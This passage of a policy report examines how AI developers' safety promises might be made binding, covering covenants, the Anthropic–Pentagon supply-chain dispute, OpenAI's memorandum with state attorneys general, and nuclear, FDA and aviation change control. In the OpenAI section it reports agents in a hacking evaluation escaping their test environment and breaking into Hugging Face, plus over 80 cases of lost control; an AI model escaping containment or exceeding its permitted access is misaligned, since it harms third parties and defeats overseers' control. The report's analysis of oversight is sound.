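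On 21 August 2026 the judge dismissed major portions, but not all, of the case against Unilever (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Ben & Jerry's co-founder Ben Cohen described the stakes to Wells-Spackman as "whether it will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with" (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026).

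The independent board has lasted 26 years and remained able to sue a much larger owner, which is a better record than DeepMind's. But the owner still controlled the foundation's money and claimed a say over who sat on the board. The term "social mission" was vague enough that both sides could claim to be following the agreement. The court took about 21 months to decide which of the 2024 claims could continue. An AI developer could train and release several models in that time, so an enforcer that cannot get a quick injunction may win its case after the danger has passed or the harm has happened.

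### The Pentagon

A government agency could buy only from developers that promise not to weaken their safeguards, and cancel the contract of any that break that promise. It may be a good enforcer because it holds no shares in the developer and is supposed to serve the public, but a safeguard may get in the way of the agency's own work.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two later disagreed over how the Pentagon could use Claude, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use the model for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's terms restricted the customer rather than the developer, as a covenant would, but the dispute shows what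 can happen when a developer refuses to relax a safety rule for a powerful buyer.

On 3 March 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, formally excluded Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain as a security risk. He relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that his use of one law, section 3252 of Title 10, was unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

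The results differ because the appeals court read the two laws differently. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Title 10 power requires the supplier to have a bad motive, while the majority found no such requirement in the supply-chain act. The majority considered it enough that the Pentagon reasonably feared Claude might refuse to work during an operation. The government had evidence that the model had declined researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malice.

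ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had noble intentions. But the majority thought the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon's worry is reasonable, since soldiers may die if a system they rely on stops working. Anthropic replies in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The exclusion covers Pentagon work, including work by other contractors, but not the rest of the federal government.

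Anthropic filed that petition on 13 October, asking the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

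If the ruling stands, binding commitments become riskier for developers that want military business. A developer that has promised an outside enforcer not to relax a rule can truthfully tell the Pentagon that it cannot do so, which often helps in a negotiation. But under the majority's reasoning, a restriction that cannot be lifted might be an even stronger ground for excluding the developer.

### A covenant against weakening

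The tried cases suggest that a covenant should name an enforcer who gains nothing from a release, define weakening precisely and continue after the original investor has gone. In plain words, it could read:

1. The company will not weaken the capability thresholds, the security standards or the duty to stop in its safety framework, as they stood on the day of signing, unless the enforcer agrees in writing. Test methods and schedules are not covered.
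2. To weaken means to lower what a safeguard requires, narrow when it applies or remove a check on it. If the parties disagree about whether a change does this, a named expert decides within 14 days, and the old text applies until then.
3. The company will publish any proposed weakening, with its reasons, 60 days before it takes effect. If keeping a safeguard would itself create a danger, the company may change it at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the enforcer agrees.
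4. Only the enforcer can waive this promise. Each waiver covers one case, and the enforcer must publish it with reasons.
5. The promise continues when an investor sells its shares or the company repays a loan. It ends three years after either side gives public notice. Anyone who buys the company or its models must make the same promise.
6. The enforcer may inspect relevant records and ask a court to order the company to comply.

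The enforcer could be a nonprofit with technical staff. The company would fund it at the start through an irrevocable trust, as Meta did for its Oversight Board. The enforcer could also hold one share, which would bring the contract under section 122(18) of Delaware's corporate law.

Like the tiered policy, this covenant would have let Anthropic lengthen its test interval in 2024 without outside approval. Anthropic would have needed the enforcer's consent for the 2025 change to security against insiders and the 2026 decision to drop the pause promise.

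An investor could not waive this promise in return for something it wanted more, as Microsoft and OpenAI did with the AGI term. The enforcer could still become too lenient. If it ignores several small breaches, the company may argue in court that the enforcer has given up its right to object. A clause requiring waivers to be in writing reduces that risk but does not remove it. Publishing the reasons for each waiver at least lets outsiders see a pattern.

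A fixed end date would make the promise worth less each month, because the company could postpone a difficult decision until the covenant expired. Leaving out an end date wouldn't solve this, since courts often let a party leave an indefinite contract after reasonable notice. The three-year notice period avoids both problems. Until the company gives notice, engineers and legislators know that at least three years remain, and the notice would warn them that the covenant is ending. The notice period also limits how long the company has to live with a bad rule if the enforcer refuses every correction.

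The covenant is most at risk when the company refinances. It survives repayment of a loan, because the enforcer's rights do not depend on the loan. But a new investor may refuse to provide money unless the enforcer first releases the company from the covenant. The enforcer would then have to choose between agreeing and risking that the company runs out of cash. Microsoft held a similar right of consent when OpenAI needed to restructure by the end of 2025, and it used the deadline to obtain better terms for itself. An enforcer could use such a deadline to obtain stronger safeguards, if it is willing to let the deal fail. If the company goes bankrupt, American law may let it abandon the covenant with the court's approval and leave the enforcer with a claim for damages.

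## Attorney-general conditions, settlements and consent decrees

A state attorney general can enforce a company's promises without depending on the company for money, and new investors cannot force the office to give up that role. In October 2025, OpenAI made several promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who in return agreed not to oppose its restructuring. The strength of such promises depends partly on the kind of document they are in.

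### Contracts, court orders and suspended charges

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties have agreed. Depending on the wording, it may be a contract or only a statement of intent. A settlement is a contract that ends a legal dispute. If a company breaks it, the government normally has to bring a new lawsuit and prove the breach. A consent decree is a settlement that a judge has entered as a court order. If the company violates the decree, the government can ask the same judge to hold it in contempt, which can bring fines that grow every day until the company obeys.

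American officials use two other kinds of agreement with large companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, issues consent orders without a judge. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a criminal charge and promise to drop it after a few years if the company meets the agreement's terms.

| Agreement | Who can enforce it, and where | What the company risks | How it ends |
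| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding memorandum or settlement | The parties, usually through a new lawsuit | An order to comply, or damages | As its terms provide, or when the parties agree |
| Consent decree | The parties, before the court that entered it | Contempt, including daily fines | On a date in the decree, or when the court lifts it |
| FTC consent order | The FTC or the Justice Department, in federal court | Civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation | Usually after 20 years, or when the FTC sets it aside |
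| Deferred prosecution agreement | Prosecutors, in the court where they filed the charge | Trial on the original charge | When the term expires and prosecutors drop the charge |

The people whom these agreements protect can rarely enforce any of them.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board controlled the whole business until 2025. In December 2024 the company proposed to separate the business from the nonprofit, which would then fund work in health, education and science. The attorneys general supervise charities and could have sued to stop the separation. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's as "all of humanity".

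Under the plan that the Delaware and California attorneys general accepted, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a new public benefit corporation through a special class of stock, Class N. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection. The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum with OpenAI that imposes largely the same conditions (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). The memorandum is closer to a contract than its title suggests.

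| Paragraph | Term |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | While the Foundation holds the Class N shares, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. |
| 7 | The Foundation must approve in writing any change to the company's stated mission or governance guidelines, any sale of the company, and any charter change that singles out the Class N shares for harm. |
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests. |
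| 9 | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee receives, by contract, an approval right over the company's actions on safety and security. |
| 11 | The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. |
| 14, 17 | Within a year, a second director besides the committee's chair must sit only on the Foundation's board. The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year. |
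| 19 | The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a material cut in the Class N rights or a move out of California. |
| 24 | The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes. |
| 27 | The memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing. |

Paragraph 8 removes the balancing that Delaware law otherwise requires of directors in a public benefit corporation. A director who voted for a risky release to protect revenue would violate the charter, but one who voted for it because she believed humanity would be better off with OpenAI in the lead probably would not, because the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar quoted in Fortune (2026), expects that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety because the mission does not mention it.

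A threshold usually lets a company release a model by deciding that it falls just short of a danger level. Under paragraph 11, the committee can still halt that release. OpenAI originally set up the committee to make recommendations to the full board, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee in September 2024, when the board gave it more authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University and sits only on the Foundation's board.

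### What the memorandum leaves out

The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. If OpenAI broke a term, Bonta would have to ask the San Francisco court to order compliance, and the company would risk contempt only if it disobeyed that order. He could also use his general powers over charities, for example by arguing that the Foundation's directors had neglected their duties.

Bonta also has no veto. If OpenAI raised the capability level at which its strictest safeguards against hacking apply, the 21-day notice requirement would not apply, because the change would affect neither the mission nor the Class N shares. The Safety and Security Committee could probably refuse to approve the change, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's approval right. Bonta might learn of the change from the news or at one of the quarterly meetings with executives that the memorandum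 guarantees. To reverse it under paragraph 8, he would need evidence that directors had considered something other than the mission.

The committee's powers have only slightly better protection. The Foundation must tell the attorney general in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period. The Foundation and the company can also amend the contract that establishes the approval right if they promptly send him the new version. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people would decide for both parties.

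The Foundation also profits when the company does well, whereas the special share held by Anthropic's trustees pays nothing. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, puts the Foundation's stake at 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion. The Foundation receives more stock if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worries that this financial interest could bias the committee towards speed. It also found that two thirds of the stockholders can remove the company's directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, so directors who put the mission ahead of investors' interests may have reason to fear removal.

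Even so, the memorandum is much stronger than a policy on a website. It has no expiry date, and the company cannot withdraw from it on its own. The directors' fiduciary duties can override the promise to keep the headquarters in California, but the safety promises have no such exception. The 2024 proposal would have left the nonprofit with no special power over safety.

### The first year

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's sworn testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and met no pushback, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. However, he was describing his own committee in a case against the organisation it oversees. Not For Private Gain (2026) called the delays encouraging but noted that nobody outside knows when or why they happened. Some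 may predate the memorandum, since the committee existed before it.

A much harder test came in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI staff had connected suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. Paragraphs 8 and 9 cover safety decisions of this kind, but the public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation.

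In its September assessment, the coalition Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. The memorandum does oblige the company to supply staff the Foundation reasonably needs. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety". That description fits poorly with the Foundation's power to halt a release. The coalition also complained that OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, before the restructuring, and had published a second, narrower framework to comply with new laws. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to update the Preparedness Framework or to get the attorney general's approval for an update.

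One of the coalition's complaints was soon out of date. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and once led alignment research at OpenAI, to its board and to the committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board, which satisfies paragraph 14. The *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, calls the appointment last-minute, though it came about seven weeks before the deadline. Its stronger criticism is that only two of the eleven directors are now free of the overlap.

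When the coalition wrote in early September, the company had not yet released its first public report, which was not due until late October. It is unclear whether the company met that deadline.

OpenAI presents the year more favourably. The Foundation credits the attorneys general with strengthening its governance and says it wants board members who will challenge prevailing assumptions. After the hack, the company published technical and independent reports, and it slowed some training while it tightened its safeguards.

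On 16 November Bonta sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court. He accuses OpenAI of testing powerful models without adequate security and monitoring, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, one under the state's unfair-competition law and one for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community at large. It also says OpenAI had told Bonta's office of more than 80 cases in which the company lost control of agents during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

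Neither claim depends on the memorandum, in which Bonta had reserved his other rights. General law gave him remedies that the memorandum lacks, including civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company worth about $500 billion at the restructuring. A different way of counting violations could produce a far larger total. The more important requests, described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), are for an order to change OpenAI's practices and for the surrender of any profits from them.

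### Facebook, Twitter and Boeing

Orders against other companies have run for much longer. In 2012 the FTC finalised a 20-year order that barred Facebook from misleading users about privacy and required an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the programme effective for the two years to February 2017. By then Facebook had known for over a year that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. It later turned out that up to 87 million people were affected. Facebook paid PwC for the assessment, and PwC relied heavily on what Facebook told it.

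After journalists exposed the affair in 2018, the FTC found that Facebook had violated the order. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its previous year's revenue, and accepted a stricter order that requires its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to personally certify compliance. Two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because the settlement protected executives from liability. The original order had not prevented the harm, but it allowed the FTC to seek a large penalty, which the agency usually cannot do for a company's first deceptive act.

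Twitter's record is similar. It accepted a 20-year order in 2011 after hackers had taken control of accounts. From 2013 to 2019 it violated the order by using phone numbers and email addresses collected for security to target advertising, and it profited from doing so. The penalty in 2022 was $150 million, about 3 percent of the previous year's revenue.

The order had a more useful effect after Musk bought Twitter that October. He told staff to give outside journalists full access to the company's systems. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, later told Congress that security employees had instead retrieved material for the journalists, which kept outsiders from reading users' private data directly. An employee who resists an instruction can cite a legal order more safely than a company policy, and the same could be true of an engineer whose manager wants to skip a safety test.

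Boeing's agreement had fewer outside checks. In January 2021 federal prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to deceive regulators about the flight-control software of its 737 MAX. Two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid more than $2.5 billion, mostly compensation to airlines, and improved its compliance programme. Boeing reported on its own progress, without an independent monitor.

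Two days before the agreement's term ended in January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Prosecutors decided that May that Boeing had breached the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. A federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea deal in December. In May 2025 the Justice Department, under a new administration, agreed not to prosecute in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. O'Connor thought this deal did too little to hold Boeing accountable, but he believed he lacked the authority to insist on a prosecution, and he dismissed the charge in November.

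In each case the company accepted stricter terms only after a failure had become public, and none of the three agreements required it to seek approval before changing a particular product. The record can't show how many violations the agreements deterred, because violations that didn't happen aren't investigated. It suggests, though, that outsiders should treat a clean compliance report as only weak evidence that a company has complied.

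### Changing a decree

A consent decree is harder to loosen than the OpenAI memorandum because the parties need a judge's approval to change it. Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge relieve a party of a judgment when applying it in the future is "no longer equitable".

The Supreme Court explained the test in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). Boston officials had agreed in a 1979 decree to build a jail with single cells. Ten years later, the sheriff asked to put two people in some of them because there were more detainees than forecast. The Court held that the party asking for a change must show a significant change in facts or law, and that the new terms must be suitably tailored to it. A judge should ordinarily refuse if the party actually anticipated the change when it signed the decree.

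This last condition suits safety promises well. A developer that promised to pause, knowing that its rivals were close, could not easily cite their closeness as a reason for release. It would have a much better reason if researchers later found that a required safeguard created a security hole. The judge would be trying to distinguish the temptation to break a promise from a change justified by new knowledge, which an amendment rule by itself cannot do. Drafters could help by stating in the decree that both sides expected fierce competition.

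*Horne v. Flores* (2009) makes release from a court order easier in some cases. A federal court had ruled in 2000 that Arizona spent too little on teaching English to pupils who were still learning it. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the lower courts had focused too narrowly on spending and should have asked whether the state was now meeting the law's aim in other ways. The majority also feared that officials might use court orders to bind their successors, but this concern is about elected governments and would probably help a company less. A developer could still use the argument about aims to claim that a new safeguard protects its model weights just as well as the one in the decree.

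Rule 60(b)(5) does not govern the OpenAI memorandum, which is a contract, or a judgment in Bonta's suit, which is in a state court. California judges apply a broadly similar test to injunctions. In either system, a contested request to change an order can take far longer than developing a model. The Boston sheriff requested a change in 1989, and three years later the Supreme Court sent his case back to the trial court to reconsider. If both sides want a change, a judge can approve it much faster, but they have to ask on the public record.

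### Who will enforce it, and for how long?

The FTC can set aside its own orders without asking a judge. In December 2024 it finalised an order that barred Rytr, a small company with an AI writing tool, from offering a service that generates customer reviews. Two of the five commissioners had dissented from the case, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chair the next month. In December 2025 the agency set the order aside, citing President Trump's AI Action Plan, which had directed it to review orders that unduly burden AI innovation.

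The FTC may well have been right to set aside its order against Rytr, since its complaint identified no false review that anyone had posted using the tool. But an order meant to last 20 years ended after one because the agency's leadership changed. If a developer had relied on such an order to make its safety promise believable, engineers and legislators would have had to predict both the developer's behaviour and the next election.

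State attorneys general face political pressure too, and both Bonta and Jennings are elected. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* argues that the restructuring was ultimately a political question, and cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked it. Altman publicly denied making that threat. Bonta's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state alongside its safety commitments. An official who wants the company to keep its jobs in the state as well as act safely has a reason to enforce gently. Still, these pressures evidently did not stop Bonta from suing about a year later. Having two states involved also helps, because Jennings or her successor could act if California's attorney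 general lost interest.

The less likely a company thinks enforcement is, the larger the penalty needs to be. In the earlier example, pausing left a company with close rivals 15 worse off than breaking its pledge, so a penalty above 15 would make it pause if the penalty were certain. If the company thinks an official has only a one-in-five chance of acting, the penalty has to exceed 75. A penalty that arrives nine years after the violation began, as Twitter's did, has to be larger still.

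Officials also need experts who understand what they are enforcing. The memorandum lets Bonta hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice. It does not pay for experts to examine a model's test results or a rewritten safety framework, where he would need technical help most.

If the California suit ends in a settlement, Bonta could ask for a court judgment that fills these gaps. The judgment could require 30 days' notice before OpenAI weakens its safety framework, provide funding for technical experts to examine the change, and set an amount to be paid for each day of a breach. It could leave out test methods, as the tiered policy does, so that engineers could still correct them quickly. A later attorney general who wanted to release OpenAI from the judgment would have to persuade a judge. But the state would have only 30 days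 to show a court that a highly technical change was dangerous, and if it failed, the change would take effect.

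## Prior approval of changes in nuclear power, medical devices and aviation

Prior approval puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to persuade a regulator before a change takes effect. Regulators of nuclear plants, medical devices and aircraft have required such approval for decades, but they cannot review every change, so they rely on change control. The company keeps a documented description of its plant or product, called the baseline, and screens each proposed change against it. It approves minor changes itself and records why, and it asks the regulator about the rest. The company therefore makes most of the decisions itself, but inspectors can read its records later.

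### How a nuclear plant makes a change

American nuclear operators screen changes under section 50.59 of Title 10 of the federal regulations. Their baseline is the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the analyses showing that its safety systems would work in an accident. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the online text of the rule, requires approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if a change would alter the technical specifications in the plant's licence. It also requires approval if the change would do any of eight things:

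1. make an accident covered by the analysis more than minimally more frequent
2. make important safety equipment more than minimally likelier to malfunction
3. make the consequences of an accident more than minimally worse
4. make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result
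7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
8. depart from the method of calculation used in the analysis

If none of these applies, the operator can go ahead. It must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months.

The NRC (1999) adopted the "minimal increase" standard after operators had applied the earlier criteria inconsistently. Its staff counted an increase in consequences as minimal if it used up no more than 10 percent of the gap between the current calculated value and the regulatory limit, subject to a second cap. An advisory committee told the NRC that nobody had properly justified the 10 percent figure, and asked how to manage a series of small changes. If each change uses 10 percent of the remaining gap and the result becomes the new baseline, seven changes use up 52 percent of the original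 gap. A developer could similarly loosen a safeguard through amendments that each look harmless compared with the previous version. Also comparing each amendment with the original text would expose the cumulative change.

The eighth item stops an operator from making a plant look safer by changing the calculation. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, NRC staff concluded in 1997 that results from two different methods cannot be compared to judge a change. The operator has to apply the same valid method to the plant before and after the change. AI developers face a similar temptation when they revise a danger test and a safeguard at the same time.

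An operator whose change fails the screen applies for a licence amendment under section 50.90. Contested amendments will generally follow a 12-month schedule under hearing rules published in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. In an emergency, another rule lets operators depart from their licence without waiting for an amendment if protecting the public requires it.

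The test for changes to emergency plans is simpler. Under section 50.54(q), quoted in an NRC presentation, an operator may change its plan without NRC approval only if it performs and keeps an analysis showing that the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness. The NRC (2009) told operators to submit changes that need approval as licence amendments. For example, an operator that wanted to give emergency staff longer to reach the site would probably have to apply for an amendment.

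This test suits a safety framework well because the company decides only whether a change reduces protection, and the regulator decides whether the reduction is justified. Under this test, Anthropic would have needed approval for its 2025 change to security against insiders, however good its reasons.

Regulators can also loosen a screen. *Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)*, a proposal among the NRC's documents, would let operators make any change to an emergency plan without prior approval and report it within 30 days. In July 2026, after President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of its rules, the NRC proposed loosening section 50.59. Under this proposal, operators could use statistical models of accident risk to show that any increase in risk is minimal. They could also adopt new calculation methods without approval if the NRC had approved their process for checking such methods.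 The NRC argues, fairly, that the present rule discourages operators from using more accurate tools.

The NRC could not loosen the rule immediately, even with a president pushing for it. The public had until 31 August to comment (Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026), and the agency's chairman hoped the commissioners would review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027 (Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). But prior approval also depends on who does the reviews. One NRC commissioner told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced staff and that "interns and fellows" would replace them (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*).

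### Voluntary promises to the NRC

Nuclear operators also make voluntary promises to the NRC, for instance to carry out an extra inspection. These "regulatory commitments" are the closest match to an AI developer's safety framework. They are written and public, and the NRC expects operators to honour them in good faith, but they are not legally binding.

According to the NRC, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy organisation, volunteered to write the guidance on changing these promises. The institute thought operators were keeping outdated commitments because they feared the NRC's reaction and found the process for changing them burdensome. The NRC (2000) accepted the guidance and encouraged operators to use it. The institute's *Guidelines for Managing NRC Commitment Changes* (1999) sets out five steps for operators.

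1. If a regulation already controls changes to the document that contains the promise, follow that regulation.
2. If not, decide whether the change is significant to safety. If it is, abandon it or take it to the NRC.
3. If the promise was to restore compliance with a legal requirement by a certain date, justify any new date and notify the NRC before the old one passes.
4. If the NRC relied on the promise, for example instead of issuing an order, notify it. If the operator has already carried out the promise, a periodic summary is enough.
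5. If the promise was meant to stop a problem from recurring and is still needed for that, report the change in the summary. Otherwise, change it without telling the NRC.

The operator answers all these questions itself, including whether the change matters to safety. According to the guidance, a sentence or two of justification should be enough in most cases.

The main protection against abuse is the NRC's (2013) instruction that its staff never rely on a voluntary commitment as a basis for approving an operator's request. If the approval depends on the commitment, staff must turn it into a legal obligation or have the operator put it in a document with formal change control, such as the safety analysis report. People who took jobs at Anthropic because of its promise to pause had no official to insist that the promise be formalized in either of these ways.

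NRC staff are supposed to audit each plant's handling of commitments every three years, which takes about 60 hours. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Management of Licensee Commitments* (2011) found that these audits varied in thoroughness and that staff disagreed about what a commitment was. The agency had not issued a formal notice over an unfulfilled commitment since 2007, but it had no system for tracking commitments, so it could not be sure whether operators had kept them. *Status of Recommendations* (Dingbaum, 2013) reports that the inspector general had closed all five of the audit's recommendations by November 2013.

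A baseline also fails if nobody compares it with what the company does. For years, operators at the Millstone plant in Connecticut moved the whole reactor core into a storage pool during refuelling, although the safety analysis treated moving about a third of it as normal. After problems there and at the Maine Yankee plant, the NRC selected eight sites for audits of how operators managed their commitments.

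### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most moderate-risk medical devices by comparing them with a device already on the market. A manufacturer needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer decides whether a change meets this standard. If it decides the change does not, it keeps a memo recording the decision in its own files.

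In 2010, Olympus began selling a redesigned duodenoscope, a flexible tube that doctors pass through the mouth into the small intestine, in the United States. It had decided the new design needed no FDA clearance. The FDA disagreed several years later and asked for an application, but the device stayed on sale. Hospitals linked it to outbreaks of drug-resistant infections, some of them fatal, and the FDA cleared a modified version in January 2016. An earlier review might not have prevented the outbreaks, since other makers' duodenoscopes spread infections too, but it would have let the FDA ask how hospitals would clean the new design.

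Reviewing each significant change separately works poorly for software that a company retrains often. In 2022 Congress authorised the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, their risks, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

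Suppose a company sells software that finds signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals, provided the software still finds at least 95 percent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. A version that passes this test can go out the same day. A version that also looks for tumours is outside the plan and needs a separate review.

An AI developer could use such a plan for the classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. An outside reviewer might approve in advance any update that blocks at least 99 percent of a secret set of attack prompts. The developer could then respond to a new jailbreak within hours, but would need the reviewer's consent to lower the 99 percent threshold. The reviewer would have to keep adding prompts as attackers learned new methods. Of the arrangements in these industries, this one suits rapid revision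 best, but it only works for changes that somebody foresaw and wouldn't help with a proposal to drop a duty to stop.

### The 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a design and for significant changes to it. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees, who remain on the manufacturers' payroll, to check compliance on its behalf.

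The 737 MAX was an update of a 1960s design with larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. The early version acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and needed readings from two kinds of sensor. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far each time it activated. A single faulty sensor could now trigger it. Under the nuclear criteria, the redesign would have needed approval, if only because it created the possibility of a malfunction with a different result.

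The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft describes how the screening failed. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA agreed. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had been redesigned. Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid extra training, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

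The MCAS software responded to false readings from one sensor in both of the crashes that led to the criminal charge against Boeing. Honest records of each screening decision might have alerted an inspector, but Boeing's description of the software was misleading. The employees who checked Boeing's work for the FAA were also surveyed internally in 2016, and 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

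The FAA also made a serious mistake by letting the MAX keep flying after the first crash, in October 2018. Its analysts estimated after that crash that, without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but did not ground the MAX while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came in March 2019. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA the power to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf.

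Delegation has a better overall record than the MAX suggests. American airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from 2009 to 2025, under a system that relied heavily on it. But aviation has independent crash investigators and decades of accident data to correct its mistakes, and AI developers have far less of either. Their employees would also have at least as much reason as people in aviation to classify a change as minor when a release depends on it. A reviewer should therefore pick some self-approved changes at random and screen them again from the original evidence.

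### Two changes to a safety framework

Suppose an AI developer has to use a nuclear-style screen. Under its baseline, a test identifies models that could help build biological weapons, such models need strong safeguards, and the company will stop if the safeguards are not ready. The company proposes to delete the duty to stop. It also wants to correct the test, which classes a model as dangerous if it gets at least 60 of 100 questions right. Researchers have found 20 faulty questions, so the company would remove them and lower the threshold to 48, which is 60 percent of the remaining 80. All the numbers are invented.

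The effect of the correction depends on what was wrong with the 20 questions. If the answer key was wrong, capable models lost marks they deserved. A model that scored 55 might have got 52 of the 80 sound questions right, which is 65 percent, so it would count as dangerous on the corrected test. If the answers had leaked onto the internet, models looked more capable than they were. A model that scored 62 might have got only 44 of the sound questions right, which is 55 percent, so the safeguards would no longer apply to it.

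| Question | Delete the duty to stop | Remove questions with wrong answer keys | Remove leaked questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does a serious accident become more than minimally likelier? | Yes | No | No, if the correction is sound |
| Does the change remove or alter a safety barrier? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the test become less cautious? | No | No | Yes |
| Who decides? | The regulator | The company | The regulator |

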